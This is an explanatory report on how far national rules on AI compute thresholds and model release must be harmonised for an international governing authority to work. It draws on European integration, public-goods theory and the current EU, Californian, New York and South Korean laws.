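# How far AI compute and model-release rules must be harmonised before a single governing authority can work

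## What a common authority would do and what harmonisation means

A common authority over advanced AI would be one body whose decisions on computing power, or on the release of AI models, apply in several countries. No such body exists for the whole world. The closest is the AI Office, a part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models across the European Union. Researchers have proposed wider versions, mostly since 2023 and mostly modelled on older institutions, such as the agency that inspects nuclear plants or the organisation that sets rules for civil aviation. Any of these bodies would operate across countries with different laws, and how similar those laws must be for it to work depends on what the body is supposed to do.

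### Compute, frontier models and release

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. During training, a model's internal numbers, called weights, change step by step until the model performs well. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal (floating-point) numbers, which *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives 2 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and ten thousand times as much, 2 × 10^25 FLOP, for GPT-4, released in 2023.

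A compute threshold is a figure on this scale above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. The AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, which the European Commission says is meant to capture the most advanced models. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 used twice that amount. A threshold can also limit speed, in FLOP per second, and then it applies to a data centre rather than a model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. This definition is workable, but not everyone agrees on it. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists four competing meanings of "frontier AI", including that the term is hype. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) requires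 capabilities that could endanger public safety, while Belfield uses size, meaning the largest training runs yet. These definitions cover different models, since a small, efficient model could be within a year of the best but use far less compute than the largest training runs. Governments have still relied on compute because, as Belfield explains, a developer can estimate it before training, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after people have begun to use it.

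Release means making a model available outside its developer. The developer may keep the weights, run the model on its own machines and let customers use it over the internet, in which case it can later withdraw the service. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. The nearest term in the AI Act is "making available on the market", which covers free or paid supply in the course of a commercial activity.

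Regulators can still govern a frontier model with a single decision at two points, when a developer acquires the compute and when it releases the model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard argument for acting at the first point. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to see, whereas compute is physical. Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. Very few firms make these chips, suppliers can refuse to sell them, and anyone with access can count them. When the paper was written, one company, ASML of the Netherlands, made all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre processors.

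It is less certain how visible the chips are in practice, and their owners are much easier to identify than their locations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, but identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with inspectors and informants would presumably do better.

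The case for acting at release is that it is the last point before copies of a model multiply. Sastry and colleagues argue that because a single copy runs on relatively little compute, nobody can reliably find every copy once the weights have spread, and that criminals or hostile states running stolen weights have little to fear from penalties. Some harms also cross borders, since a model might help design a pathogen in one country and the design might circulate in others. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on use alone cannot contain the most severe risks, and that regulators must also oversee development.

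The two controls together still leave gaps. A model can do damage inside the company that built it before any release, and Sastry and colleagues think the damage could be worse there, since the model may have access to private code and its own weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not cover the compute used to run a model after training, known as inference compute, although heavy use of it is one way to get frontier performance from a model that stayed under the training limit. The paper treats thresholds only as a first screen.

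### Six functions, from weakest to strongest

Much of the early debate was about which existing institution to copy. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), which came out of a workshop with experts on aviation, nuclear energy, climate science, particle physics and finance, argues that the debate should instead start with which functions AI needs. That advice is sound, although Microsoft is one of the companies that such an authority would govern, and its own list of functions (managing severe risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus, widening access) does not mention licences or refusals by name. A UN advisory body also started with functions in its interim report, and the UN (2023) announcement mentions seven, including horizon scanning for risks.

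For the question of harmonisation, a more useful list ranks an authority's possible powers by how far each displaces national decisions. From least to most, the authority could set standards, collect reports, inspect, license, allocate compute, and forbid a release. Each power requires a different amount of shared law.

Setting standards needs almost no harmonisation. The body publishes a technical rule or a code of conduct, and governments and firms follow it if they choose. Most international work on AI has stayed at this level. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, describe two recommendations of this kind. One is from the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, and all 38 members and eight other countries have joined it. The other is from UNESCO, the UN's body for education and culture, and has the support of 193 countries. Neither is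 legally binding, and both address governments, not companies. Golpayegani and colleagues think that this has limited their practical effect, though stricter terms would probably have attracted fewer countries.

An authority that collects reports needs supporting laws in each member country. These laws must require developers and data-centre owners to report their training runs or their chips, ensure that reports from every country count the same things, and permit someone to send commercial secrets abroad. Inspectors also need a legal right to enter data centres, and there is no single inspection system if they can enter freely in one member country but must wait for a court order in another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have an international authority monitor every training run above a set number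 of FLOP.

Under a licensing system, an activity is unlawful until the authority allows it. A licence means little unless every member country prohibits the activity without one. Belfield expects national regimes to introduce licensing in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need regulators' approval before the run, as is already the case for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

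Allocating compute goes further, because the authority decides who gets how much of a scarce good. Sastry and colleagues discuss several uses of this power, including steering chips towards beneficial projects, spreading them across and within countries, and changing the overall pace of AI progress. Members would need common laws on who may own chips and on what terms, and an agreed way to divide them up, which is closer to settling a budget than to writing a safety rule.

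The strongest power is to forbid a release, after the developer has already spent its money and built the model. A refusal also has to take effect everywhere at once, because if publication stays lawful in even one country, anyone could obtain the weights. Belfield calls the national version of this power "release gate regulation". If independent tests fail to show that a model is acceptably safe, the regulator can ask for more tests or safeguards, or withhold its authorisation.

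Koopmanschap and Barten went through eight proposals for international agreements and noted the measures in each. Their review gives some idea of the powers people have asked for.

| Measure | Proposals that include it (of eight) |
|---|---|
| Registry of where chips are | 7 |
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Reporting of compute use | 5 |
| Approval by an authority before training | 4 |
| Licensing of developers or users | 2 |
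| Caps on chip production | 2 |

Fewer of the proposals support the stronger powers, roughly as one would expect. But the sample is narrow, because Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals with detailed technical measures and looked only at control of hardware. Their categories therefore don't include approval of model releases.

National law currently provides little for the upper half of the list. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no prohibition that takes effect at a stated level of capability. Only nine of the bodies in its data are dedicated AI regulators, and the rest are mostly older agencies with AI added to their work. It found no body, including the EU's AI Office, with a stated duty to monitor compliance with a prohibition.

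### Three families of proposal

The best-known idea is an inspection agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts how the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 strengthened the IAEA. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, would write common safeguards, monitor firms and data centres directly, and help members share in the benefits of AI. A second treaty would keep advanced chips from countries without a certified regime. Critics have objected that AI is software and cannot be inspected like uranium. Belfield accepts this about finished models but argues that training runs can be inspected because they need costly equipment and a great deal of electricity.

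Trager and colleagues prefer to certify whole jurisdictions. An international organisation would audit each country's AI laws and regulators, as happens in civil aviation, and those regulators would oversee the firms.

A third kind of proposal would have an international body hold the compute itself, so that developers train frontier models on machines they do not control. Belfield proposes something close to this, a partnership led by the United States and its allies that would concentrate frontier training in heavily secured facilities. Sastry and colleagues also list a joint AI megaproject among the ways of steering compute.

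The families have no sharp boundaries. Belfield places inspection of firms and certification of countries on a spectrum, and a body could begin with one and later move to the other. None of the families is close to operating. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international compute proposals as at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and adds that they depend on technical tools that are not yet good enough for the purpose, such as meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of what a chip has computed.

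### Four kinds of harmonisation

Harmonisation means making the laws of different jurisdictions the same, or close enough for a stated purpose. Laws that are close enough for one purpose can be too far apart for another. European lawyers distinguish two degrees of harmonisation, and two other arrangements let countries trade or cooperate while their laws stay different. To illustrate all four, suppose that a Dutch firm makes a bicycle helmet and wants to sell it in Italy (the figures are invented).

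Minimum harmonisation sets a common floor that each country may exceed. For example, the Netherlands and Italy must both require bicycle helmets to protect the head in a fall of one metre, but Italy may require protection for two metres. Every cyclist is then protected in a fall of at least one metre, but Italy may refuse a Dutch helmet that meets only the one-metre standard unless the common law also guarantees free entry to any helmet that meets the floor.

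Under maximum harmonisation, the common rule is one metre, and no country may require more or less. Passing one test gives access to both markets. But if Italian doctors later conclude that one metre is too little, Italy cannot tighten the rule alone and has to persuade the other countries to change it for everyone.

Mutual recognition requires no common test. The Netherlands keeps testing helmets at one metre and Italy at two, but each accepts what the other has approved, so a Dutch helmet can be sold in Milan beside Italian ones that passed a harder test. Countries can agree to this quickly because none has to rewrite its rules, but manufacturers benefit from seeking approval in the laxest country. Moving an activity to the jurisdiction with the weakest rules is called regulatory arbitrage, and mutual recognition alone cannot prevent it.

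Under equivalence, a country accepts another's approvals only after judging that the other's rules achieve the same result as its own, whereas mutual recognition obliges it to accept them as they stand. Italy would examine the Dutch helmet test, which might use a heavier weight and a shorter drop, and accept Dutch helmets if it found that the test ensures as much protection as the Italian one. If the Dutch later relaxed their test, Italy could withdraw its finding of equivalence.

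Real systems combine these approaches. According to Trager and colleagues, an international organisation sets minimum standards for civil aviation that countries can and do exceed, and China recognises foreign flight-crew licences if they were issued under rules that meet or exceed those minimums. Because recognition depends on a common minimum, countries gain less from lax rules. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs testing schemes for electrical equipment, forbids members to repeat a test that another member has done, so that nobody can use a second test as a trade barrier.

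Italy can stop a helmet at the border but not open weights, and this difference affects all four arrangements. If the Netherlands allows a developer to publish a model's weights, people in Italy can get them whether or not Italy recognises Dutch approvals. A model that runs only on its developer's machines is more like a helmet, because a country can order the developer not to serve customers there.

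### European integration in outline

European countries have used all four arrangements, and on some subjects have gone further and created a single authority. In 1951 six countries (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) signed a treaty that put their coal and steel industries under a High Authority, whose decisions could bind firms directly. In 1957 the same six agreed on a common market, with no customs duties among themselves and one tariff towards everyone else. Differing national product rules still blocked trade, and in 1986 the members, by then twelve, signed the Single European Act, which let them pass most market rules by a weighted majority instead of unanimously and set the end of 1992 as the deadline for completing a single market. The Maastricht Treaty, signed in 1992, set convergence criteria, which are measurable conditions a country must meet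 before it joins a common arrangement. These covered inflation, public deficits and debt, interest rates and exchange rates. The euro began in 1999 with eleven countries, which handed their monetary policy to the European Central Bank. National authorities supervised banks until 2014, when, after a severe financial crisis, the European Central Bank took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area as the first part of the banking union.

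The comparison with AI covers which powers moved to a common body and in what order, which laws the members had already aligned by then, and which laws they left alone. The steps did not follow a tidy order. Coal and steel had a common authority before there was a common market, and the euro was fifteen years old before its largest banks had a common supervisor. Published comparisons for AI have mostly used the IAEA, aviation and shipping, and, in finance, bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The parallels with the euro and the single market are therefore largely inference, and each has to be tested against the function it is meant to explain.

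## Which rules have to match and which can differ

Countries disagree about much of AI law, but most of these differences would not harm a common authority. A difference matters when someone in one member country can use it to undo a decision the authority has made for all members. Identifying such differences requires knowing why countries would act together on a subject and how much one country's lax rules reduce the others' protection.

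### Four reasons to act together

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) accept in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* that cooperation between states is complex and costly, and use four factors to identify the AI issues that justify it.

Cross-border externalities are harms or benefits that reach people outside the country that made the decision. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) describe researchers at a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, who used AI to search for toxic molecules. After a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many that the software rated as far more toxic. Such a list is as dangerous to people in other countries as it is to people in the United States.

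Regulatory arbitrage is much older than AI. United Nations University compares it with how early sea merchants avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast in another jurisdiction.

Some governments would lack the capacity to supervise AI even if they passed the right laws. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that governing AI through compute depends on the states that host the data centres, because those states have legal authority over machines on their territory. A government whose country hosts no data centres cannot govern AI this way.

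Interoperability is the ability of national systems to work together. *Position* (2026) argues that without common technical standards, one jurisdiction may class an AI system as low risk and another as high risk, leaving the developer to pay for two assessments.

Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas.

| Policy area | What it covers | Benefit of acting internationally |
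|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Duties of companies that rent out computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Marks that show whether AI made a picture or text | Strong |
| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Reports of accidents and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Steps a developer takes to find and reduce risks | Strong |
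| Data privacy | Use of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
| Chip distribution | Who gets advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Preventing unfair treatment of groups of people | Lower or mixed |

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that helped produce the paper, concludes that governments should handle the last four nationally, or at least with less international machinery.

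Oversight of compute providers does well on this test, but distribution of chips does not. A likely reason is that a customer refused by a provider in one country can rent similar machines in another over the internet, so providers everywhere need similar duties. Countries have to bargain over chips because one country's share comes out of another's, and harmonising their laws does not settle who should get more.

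Countries can benefit greatly from acting together without having the same laws. For example, they can pool reports of AI accidents and still punish the companies responsible quite differently. The four factors call for different amounts of shared law. Arbitrage is a reason to make rules equally strict. Interoperability requires common formats and definitions, but two countries can use the same risk scale and prohibit different things. A government that lacks capacity probably needs trained inspectors more than a new statute. For externalities, the amount of shared law needed depends on how the efforts of separate countries combine.

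### How separate efforts add up

A public good is something that benefits everyone in a group, whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what the members contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the contributions can combine in other ways. If x₁ to xₙ are the members' contributions and X is the amount that everyone enjoys, then the main cases are:

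- sum of efforts: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest effort: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best effort: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A chain is a weakest-effort good because it can bear no more than its weakest link. A search for a cure is close to a best-effort good because one success is enough for everybody. Scott Barrett, another economist, later sorted problems between countries in much the same way in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

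Neither of them was writing about AI, so what follows is inference, with invented figures. Suppose that five countries, A to E, hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that E doesn't adopt the others' rules. If the other four obey a cap on training compute, the cap covers 90 per cent of that compute. If the same four prohibit publication of a dangerous model's weights but E permits it, people in all five countries can download the model. On a scale of control from 0 to 10, A to D might each score 8 and E might score 0. The average is 6.4, but everyone's protection is 0. With testing, one country's work can be enough for all five. If A runs an excellent evaluation and shares the results, the other four can use them even if they have no testing institutes.

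| Measure | How efforts combine | Result in the example | Law that members must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on total compute | Sum | The cap covers 90 per cent | One way of counting; the limits themselves may differ |
| Ban on publishing dangerous weights | Weakest effort | Nobody has protection | The same ban on the same models, in force everywhere at once |
| Safety evaluation | Best effort | All five can use A's result | Permission to share results, and an agreed account of what the test measures |

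The cap belongs under "sum" only if its purpose is to slow the growth of total compute. It might instead be meant to prevent any single training run above a certain size. If the world has a million AI chips and such a run needs 50,000, E's 100,000 chips are enough for two runs, so the cap fails even though it covers 90 per cent of the chips. Anyone proposing a compute cap therefore has to specify its purpose before working out how many countries must join. Coverage is also unlikely to stay at 90 per cent, because developers can send their next order of chips to E.

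For open weights, the weakest-effort formula understates protection in one respect, because E's lax law does damage only if somebody in E has a dangerous model to publish. Cornes (2007) treats the weakest-effort formula as an extreme and calls the milder cases "weaker link". In a correction to his own paper, Hirshleifer (1985) wrote these cases as a weighted sum, ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving the smallest the heaviest weights. If E's score has a weight of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1, protection is 0.6 × 0 + 4 × 0.1 × 8 = 3.2. One more point of control in E then adds 0.6, whereas one more point in A adds only 0.1, so a common authority would do six times as much good by working on its laxest neighbour as by perfecting the rules of its strictest member.

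The incentive to shirk also differs between these cases. Hirshleifer found that, compared with cases where everyone's efforts are added together, members fall less far short of the ideal when the weakest effort counts and further short when the best effort counts. When everyone depends on the lowest contribution, a member who contributes less reduces its own protection too. If one good contribution is enough, everyone can wait for somebody else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who chose in turn, and the results strongly agreed with the theory. For AI, this suggests that shared evaluations may need common funding, even though they need little common law.

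The good news about weakest-effort goods holds only if everyone wants roughly the same amount of them. In Hirshleifer's corrected analysis of two members, the level settles where the less willing one would choose to stop. If A wants control at level 8 and E is content with 3, both get 3, and anything A does beyond that is wasted. Every step from 3 towards 8 helps A but leaves E worse off, so A has to pay E or put pressure on it. A country that earns money by hosting developers who dislike regulation may prefer a level of 0. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that suitable institutions can produce more cooperation in these intermediate cases, but it starts from identical countries, and the countries that build AI differ greatly.

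These cases provide a test for each power of a common authority. Laws have to be identical where the laxest country decides the outcome for everyone and no border control can contain the result. They need only be equivalent where members rely on one another's work, such as a chip count or an inspection, and can check that it is good enough. They may differ where the effects stay within one country, or where extra effort in one country makes up for a shortfall in another. By this test, laws on bias can mostly differ, model evaluations need to be equivalent, and only a few release rules have to be identical.

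### What harmonising costs

A common authority should require identical laws only where it needs them, because they have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which uses the same four factors as Dennis and colleagues, notes that international coordination limits sovereignty and regulatory experimentation, can mean long negotiations among countries with different values, and leaves governments less room to adapt rules to local conditions.

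Losing the chance to experiment is serious because nobody yet knows which kind of AI law works best. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2024) contrasts the European Union, which applies one package of duties to every system it calls high-risk, with the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, which tend to regulate each use of AI separately. Park prefers separate rules because he thinks a system that raises only a safety problem should not also have to meet every fairness and privacy requirement. While both kinds of law exist, their results can be compared to see whether he is right. He proposes much less harmonisation, with national institutes testing models against international standards and accepting one another's results.

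A common rule can also be wrong and hard to change. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, collects laws that failed because they used an imperfect stand-in for what their drafters cared about. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing an orbit, so it was never "in orbit" under the treaty. The two countries did not agree on a better ban until 1979. The US Congress made a similar mistake in 1992, when it wrote detailed rules for digital music recorders. It expected tape to dominate and left recordings on computer hard drives out of the definition. The first portable MP3 players copied music from hard drives, so the rules did not apply to them.

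The Institute includes compute thresholds among such stand-ins but does not rule them out, since a speed limit is easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely. When a stand-in fails, a country can amend its own statute, but amending a treaty usually requires the other parties' consent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes regular reviews of safety standards, together with mutual recognition, as a remedy. Reviews would help only if the authority could change the technical figures without renegotiating the whole agreement.

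Large companies have the staff to sit on standards committees and can shape a common rule to suit themselves. *Position* supports common technical standards but warns that they can entrench big firms and exclude small ones and those from poorer countries. It calls for standards that are open, cheap to apply, and sit underneath national laws instead of replacing them. The objection is real, but it isn't clearly a reason to leave laws as they are, because a company with a legal department in every country copes with five different sets of rules much better than a start-up does.

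The same words can also have different effects in different legal systems. In 1998 the US Congress banned devices for breaking copy protection, with physical boxes in mind. Pirates used software instead, and courts applied the ban to people who posted code online and upheld it, although earlier judgments had treated code as constitutionally protected expression. A treaty clause against publishing model weights could face a similar challenge in American courts but none in many other countries, and its drafters could not be sure it would survive.

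Negotiators who want everyone to sign may settle for a weak common minimum, which could be worse than having none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies in an AI system's supply chain, each investing in the system's performance and safety. A weak safety minimum can leave the system less safe than no regulation would. A well-chosen minimum can leave both companies better off, because each can count on the other to meet it, but regulating only one of them does not bring the full gain. Governments may behave differently from companies in a supply chain, but the model gives a reason to doubt that every agreed minimum is an improvement.

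### One central body or many

Before most of today's AI laws existed, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of other international regimes to ask, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, whether AI needs a central organisation or can rely on a fragmented set of institutions. They cite efficiency and political power as arguments for a central body. Their arguments against it are that the institution could be slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to attract many countries while making strict rules. They say other considerations depend on how the institution is designed.

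The efficiency argument holds only if separate bodies would otherwise repeat the same work. That is plausible for testing models, where five institutes may run much the same tests on the same system, but less so for bias, where each country would apply its own discrimination law.

The conflict between wide membership and strict rules is also more serious for some of the authority's powers than for others. In the five-country example, if a club of four that holds 90 per cent of the world's compute halves its own, the world total falls by 45 per cent. A treaty mild enough for all five to sign might cut the total by only 20 per cent, so the strict club cuts compute more. A ban on publishing dangerous weights may fail either way, because weights could still be published in E under a four-country ban, and a ban that E would accept might be too weak to prevent publication.

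The choice has also changed since 2020, because governments have started many AI initiatives. Brookings, an American think tank, lists the G7's work on AI, European legislation, a network of national safety institutes, a Council of Europe convention and new UN processes, among others. A central body founded now would have to take over some of this work or fit around it.

### Governments and companies in competition

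Cihon and colleagues ask what arrangement would be best, whereas Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), use a three-step game to describe what governments and companies are likely to do.

A government first regulates conduct on its own territory, where it has the police and staff to monitor and enforce its rules. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad while still serving the same customers. If they move it, the government either accepts this or extends its law beyond its borders. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and offered the resulting service to Europeans without copying anything in Europe. Avoiding rules this way is harder for a car maker, because officials can seize its cars at a port. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored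 in European data centres, Congress changed the law in 2018 to cover data that American companies hold anywhere.

Lancieri and colleagues then consider how governments compete. A country with light rules can attract companies and share in their profits while the harm falls elsewhere, as they say Ireland has done within the European Union. Other governments may write rules that favour their own industry. The result depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies lose by making a separate product for each market. Different national laws coexist when separate products are cheap, as with consumer protection. If separate products are expensive and governments want similar things, governments harmonise their rules, as many have partly done on company mergers. Sometimes one large market's strict rule spreads without a treaty because companies prefer to make a single product. Apple,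 for example, sells its new iPhones worldwide with the charging socket that European law requires. The market splits when governments insist on their own rules however much separate products cost.

For AI, Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, probably within groups of friendly countries. They think governments care too much about national security and leading in AI to accept either a global agreement or rules made in Brussels. If they are right, an authority could form inside such a group and do useful work on shared testing or total compute, but it could not stop a release outside the group.

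The forecast's assumptions are not equally strong. One is that data will replace chips as the scarcest input to AI. An authority over compute would lose much of its power if chips became plentiful. Lancieri and colleagues point out that the chip shortage was worst in 2022 and 2023. But they also say that very few firms know how to build or run chip factories and that money alone cannot fix this, which is a reason to expect chips to stay scarce. *Beyond Training* describes the growing use of compute after training, which is another reason to expect this.

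They also assume that different national rules make AI worse or more expensive, because companies can no longer build one product for the world. This is convincing for rules about training, since few companies could afford a separate frontier model for each country. It is less convincing for rules about use, because a company can run one model and switch features on or off by country. Pressure to harmonise should therefore be strongest for rules that apply before release.

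Applying a law abroad works only on companies that have something to lose in the jurisdiction that made it. A company that sells access to its model may comply with European rules to avoid a fine or the loss of European customers, but those threats mean little to someone who gives the weights away and has no business in Europe.

The assumption about national advantage is the most disputed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that countries do not have to give up regulation to compete, because regulation lets them use powerful technology while managing its risks. That could be true and the forecast could still hold, because the forecast depends on what governments believe. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has argued that the United States saw no reason to limit its AI industry by treaty, and that China could not accept outside access to confidential weights and training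 processes. In a later summary of their work, Lancieri and colleagues treat President Trump's January 2025 order withdrawing several of the previous administration's AI safety measures as a move towards fragmentation.

They also warn that harmonisation may happen because companies persuade governments to adopt the same weak rules. A common authority would then have almost nothing to enforce. In their view, a broad system of strict common rules would require governments to agree that AI threatens humanity and needs safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. They saw no such agreement when they wrote.

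## Defining and counting compute in the same way

Every power over compute, from collecting reports to capping training runs, depends on a compute figure calculated for a particular model. If two countries calculate it differently, a common authority cannot compare their models or add up their totals. The laws now in force differ in their thresholds and, less visibly, in what they count as compute.

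In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, which has traditionally taken most of the compute. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower material and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They may also train the model on synthetic data, which an AI generates. A law can count the compute used for all of this work or only part of it.

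### The thresholds now in law

| Jurisdiction | Threshold | What goes into the total | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | All training before release, including reinforcement learning and non-public synthetic data | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
| California | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | Publish a report before release and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and send risk assessments to the state |
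| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Close to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |
| South Korea | 10^26 FLOP, plus conditions on the technology and its risks | Cumulative training compute | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor incidents |

Under the current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong to the class "with systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the class, using criteria listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* that include the number of parameters and the size of the data set. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk AI systems in July 2026, but the duties on general-purpose models did not change, according to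 Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

California's law, SB 53, sets its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that the total includes compute used for reinforcement learning and later modifications. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the four main duties, some of which apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern catastrophic risk, which includes contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people, according to the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The EU's definition of systemic risk is wider and also covers harm to fundamental rights.

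New York began with a different test and then adopted California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* describes an original version of the state's RAISE Act whose test required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. That version also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, if they cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed an amendment in March 2026 that adopted California's definition of a frontier model, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that revenue replaced compute as the test of a large developer. A developer can now use the same compute figure in both states, but its duties still differ. It has 72 hours to report a safety incident in New York and normally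 15 days in California.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a government decree. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services use no compute threshold. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator if their public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The rules therefore cover a small model with a large audience but may not cover a huge model without one. A common authority that included China could not just average the existing thresholds, because China would have to start collecting compute figures that these rules do not use.

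### Working out the figure for one model

Developers usually estimate pre-training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, are needed when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when training works backwards to correct the weights. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters.

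Take an invented model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 3.3 × 10^13 tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) ≈ 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The Commission also accepts an estimate based on the hardware, which is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose the developer used 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, for 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. If the developer assumes that the chips achieved 40 per cent of their top speed, the total is again 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP. It could in good faith assume 50 per cent instead, as the Commission does in its own worked examples, and the total would rise by a quarter to 9.9 × 10^25, almost at the American threshold.

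Suppose the developer then spends a further 3 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, bringing the total to about 1.09 × 10^26. This changes little in Europe, because pre-training alone took the model well past 10^25. The developer could work that out before the run began, and from then it had two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission treats everything the same developer does to the model after pre-training as part of the model's lifecycle, so the European duties on testing, risk and security continue to apply.

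California counts reinforcement learning, which takes the model over the state's 10^26 threshold. The developer therefore has to publish a report before release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue is above $500 million, it must also produce a safety framework and risk assessments. From January 2027, the model would be a frontier model in New York too. It would also pass South Korea's compute threshold, though it would have to meet the decree's other conditions as well. If these three laws counted only pre-training, none of them would cover the model.

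It also matters who does the extra training. Suppose the first developer publishes the weights after pre-training and a second firm adds the reinforcement learning. The Commission treats the second firm as the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, here about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The firm would exceed that limit at 3 × 10^25 but not at 2.5 × 10^25. California, however, adds later modifications to the original run, and even the smaller amount brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26, which is above its threshold. The second firm could therefore have a frontier model in California while in Europe it has only adapted another firm's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third rule as a way to spare most firms that fine-tune models, which is a reasonable aim, but two regulators could still assign the same model to different firms.

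### What the definitions leave open

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. If it merges existing models, it has to count the compute used to train them. It may leave out compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can download. It may also leave out compute used to train a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, or to train the larger model in distillation.

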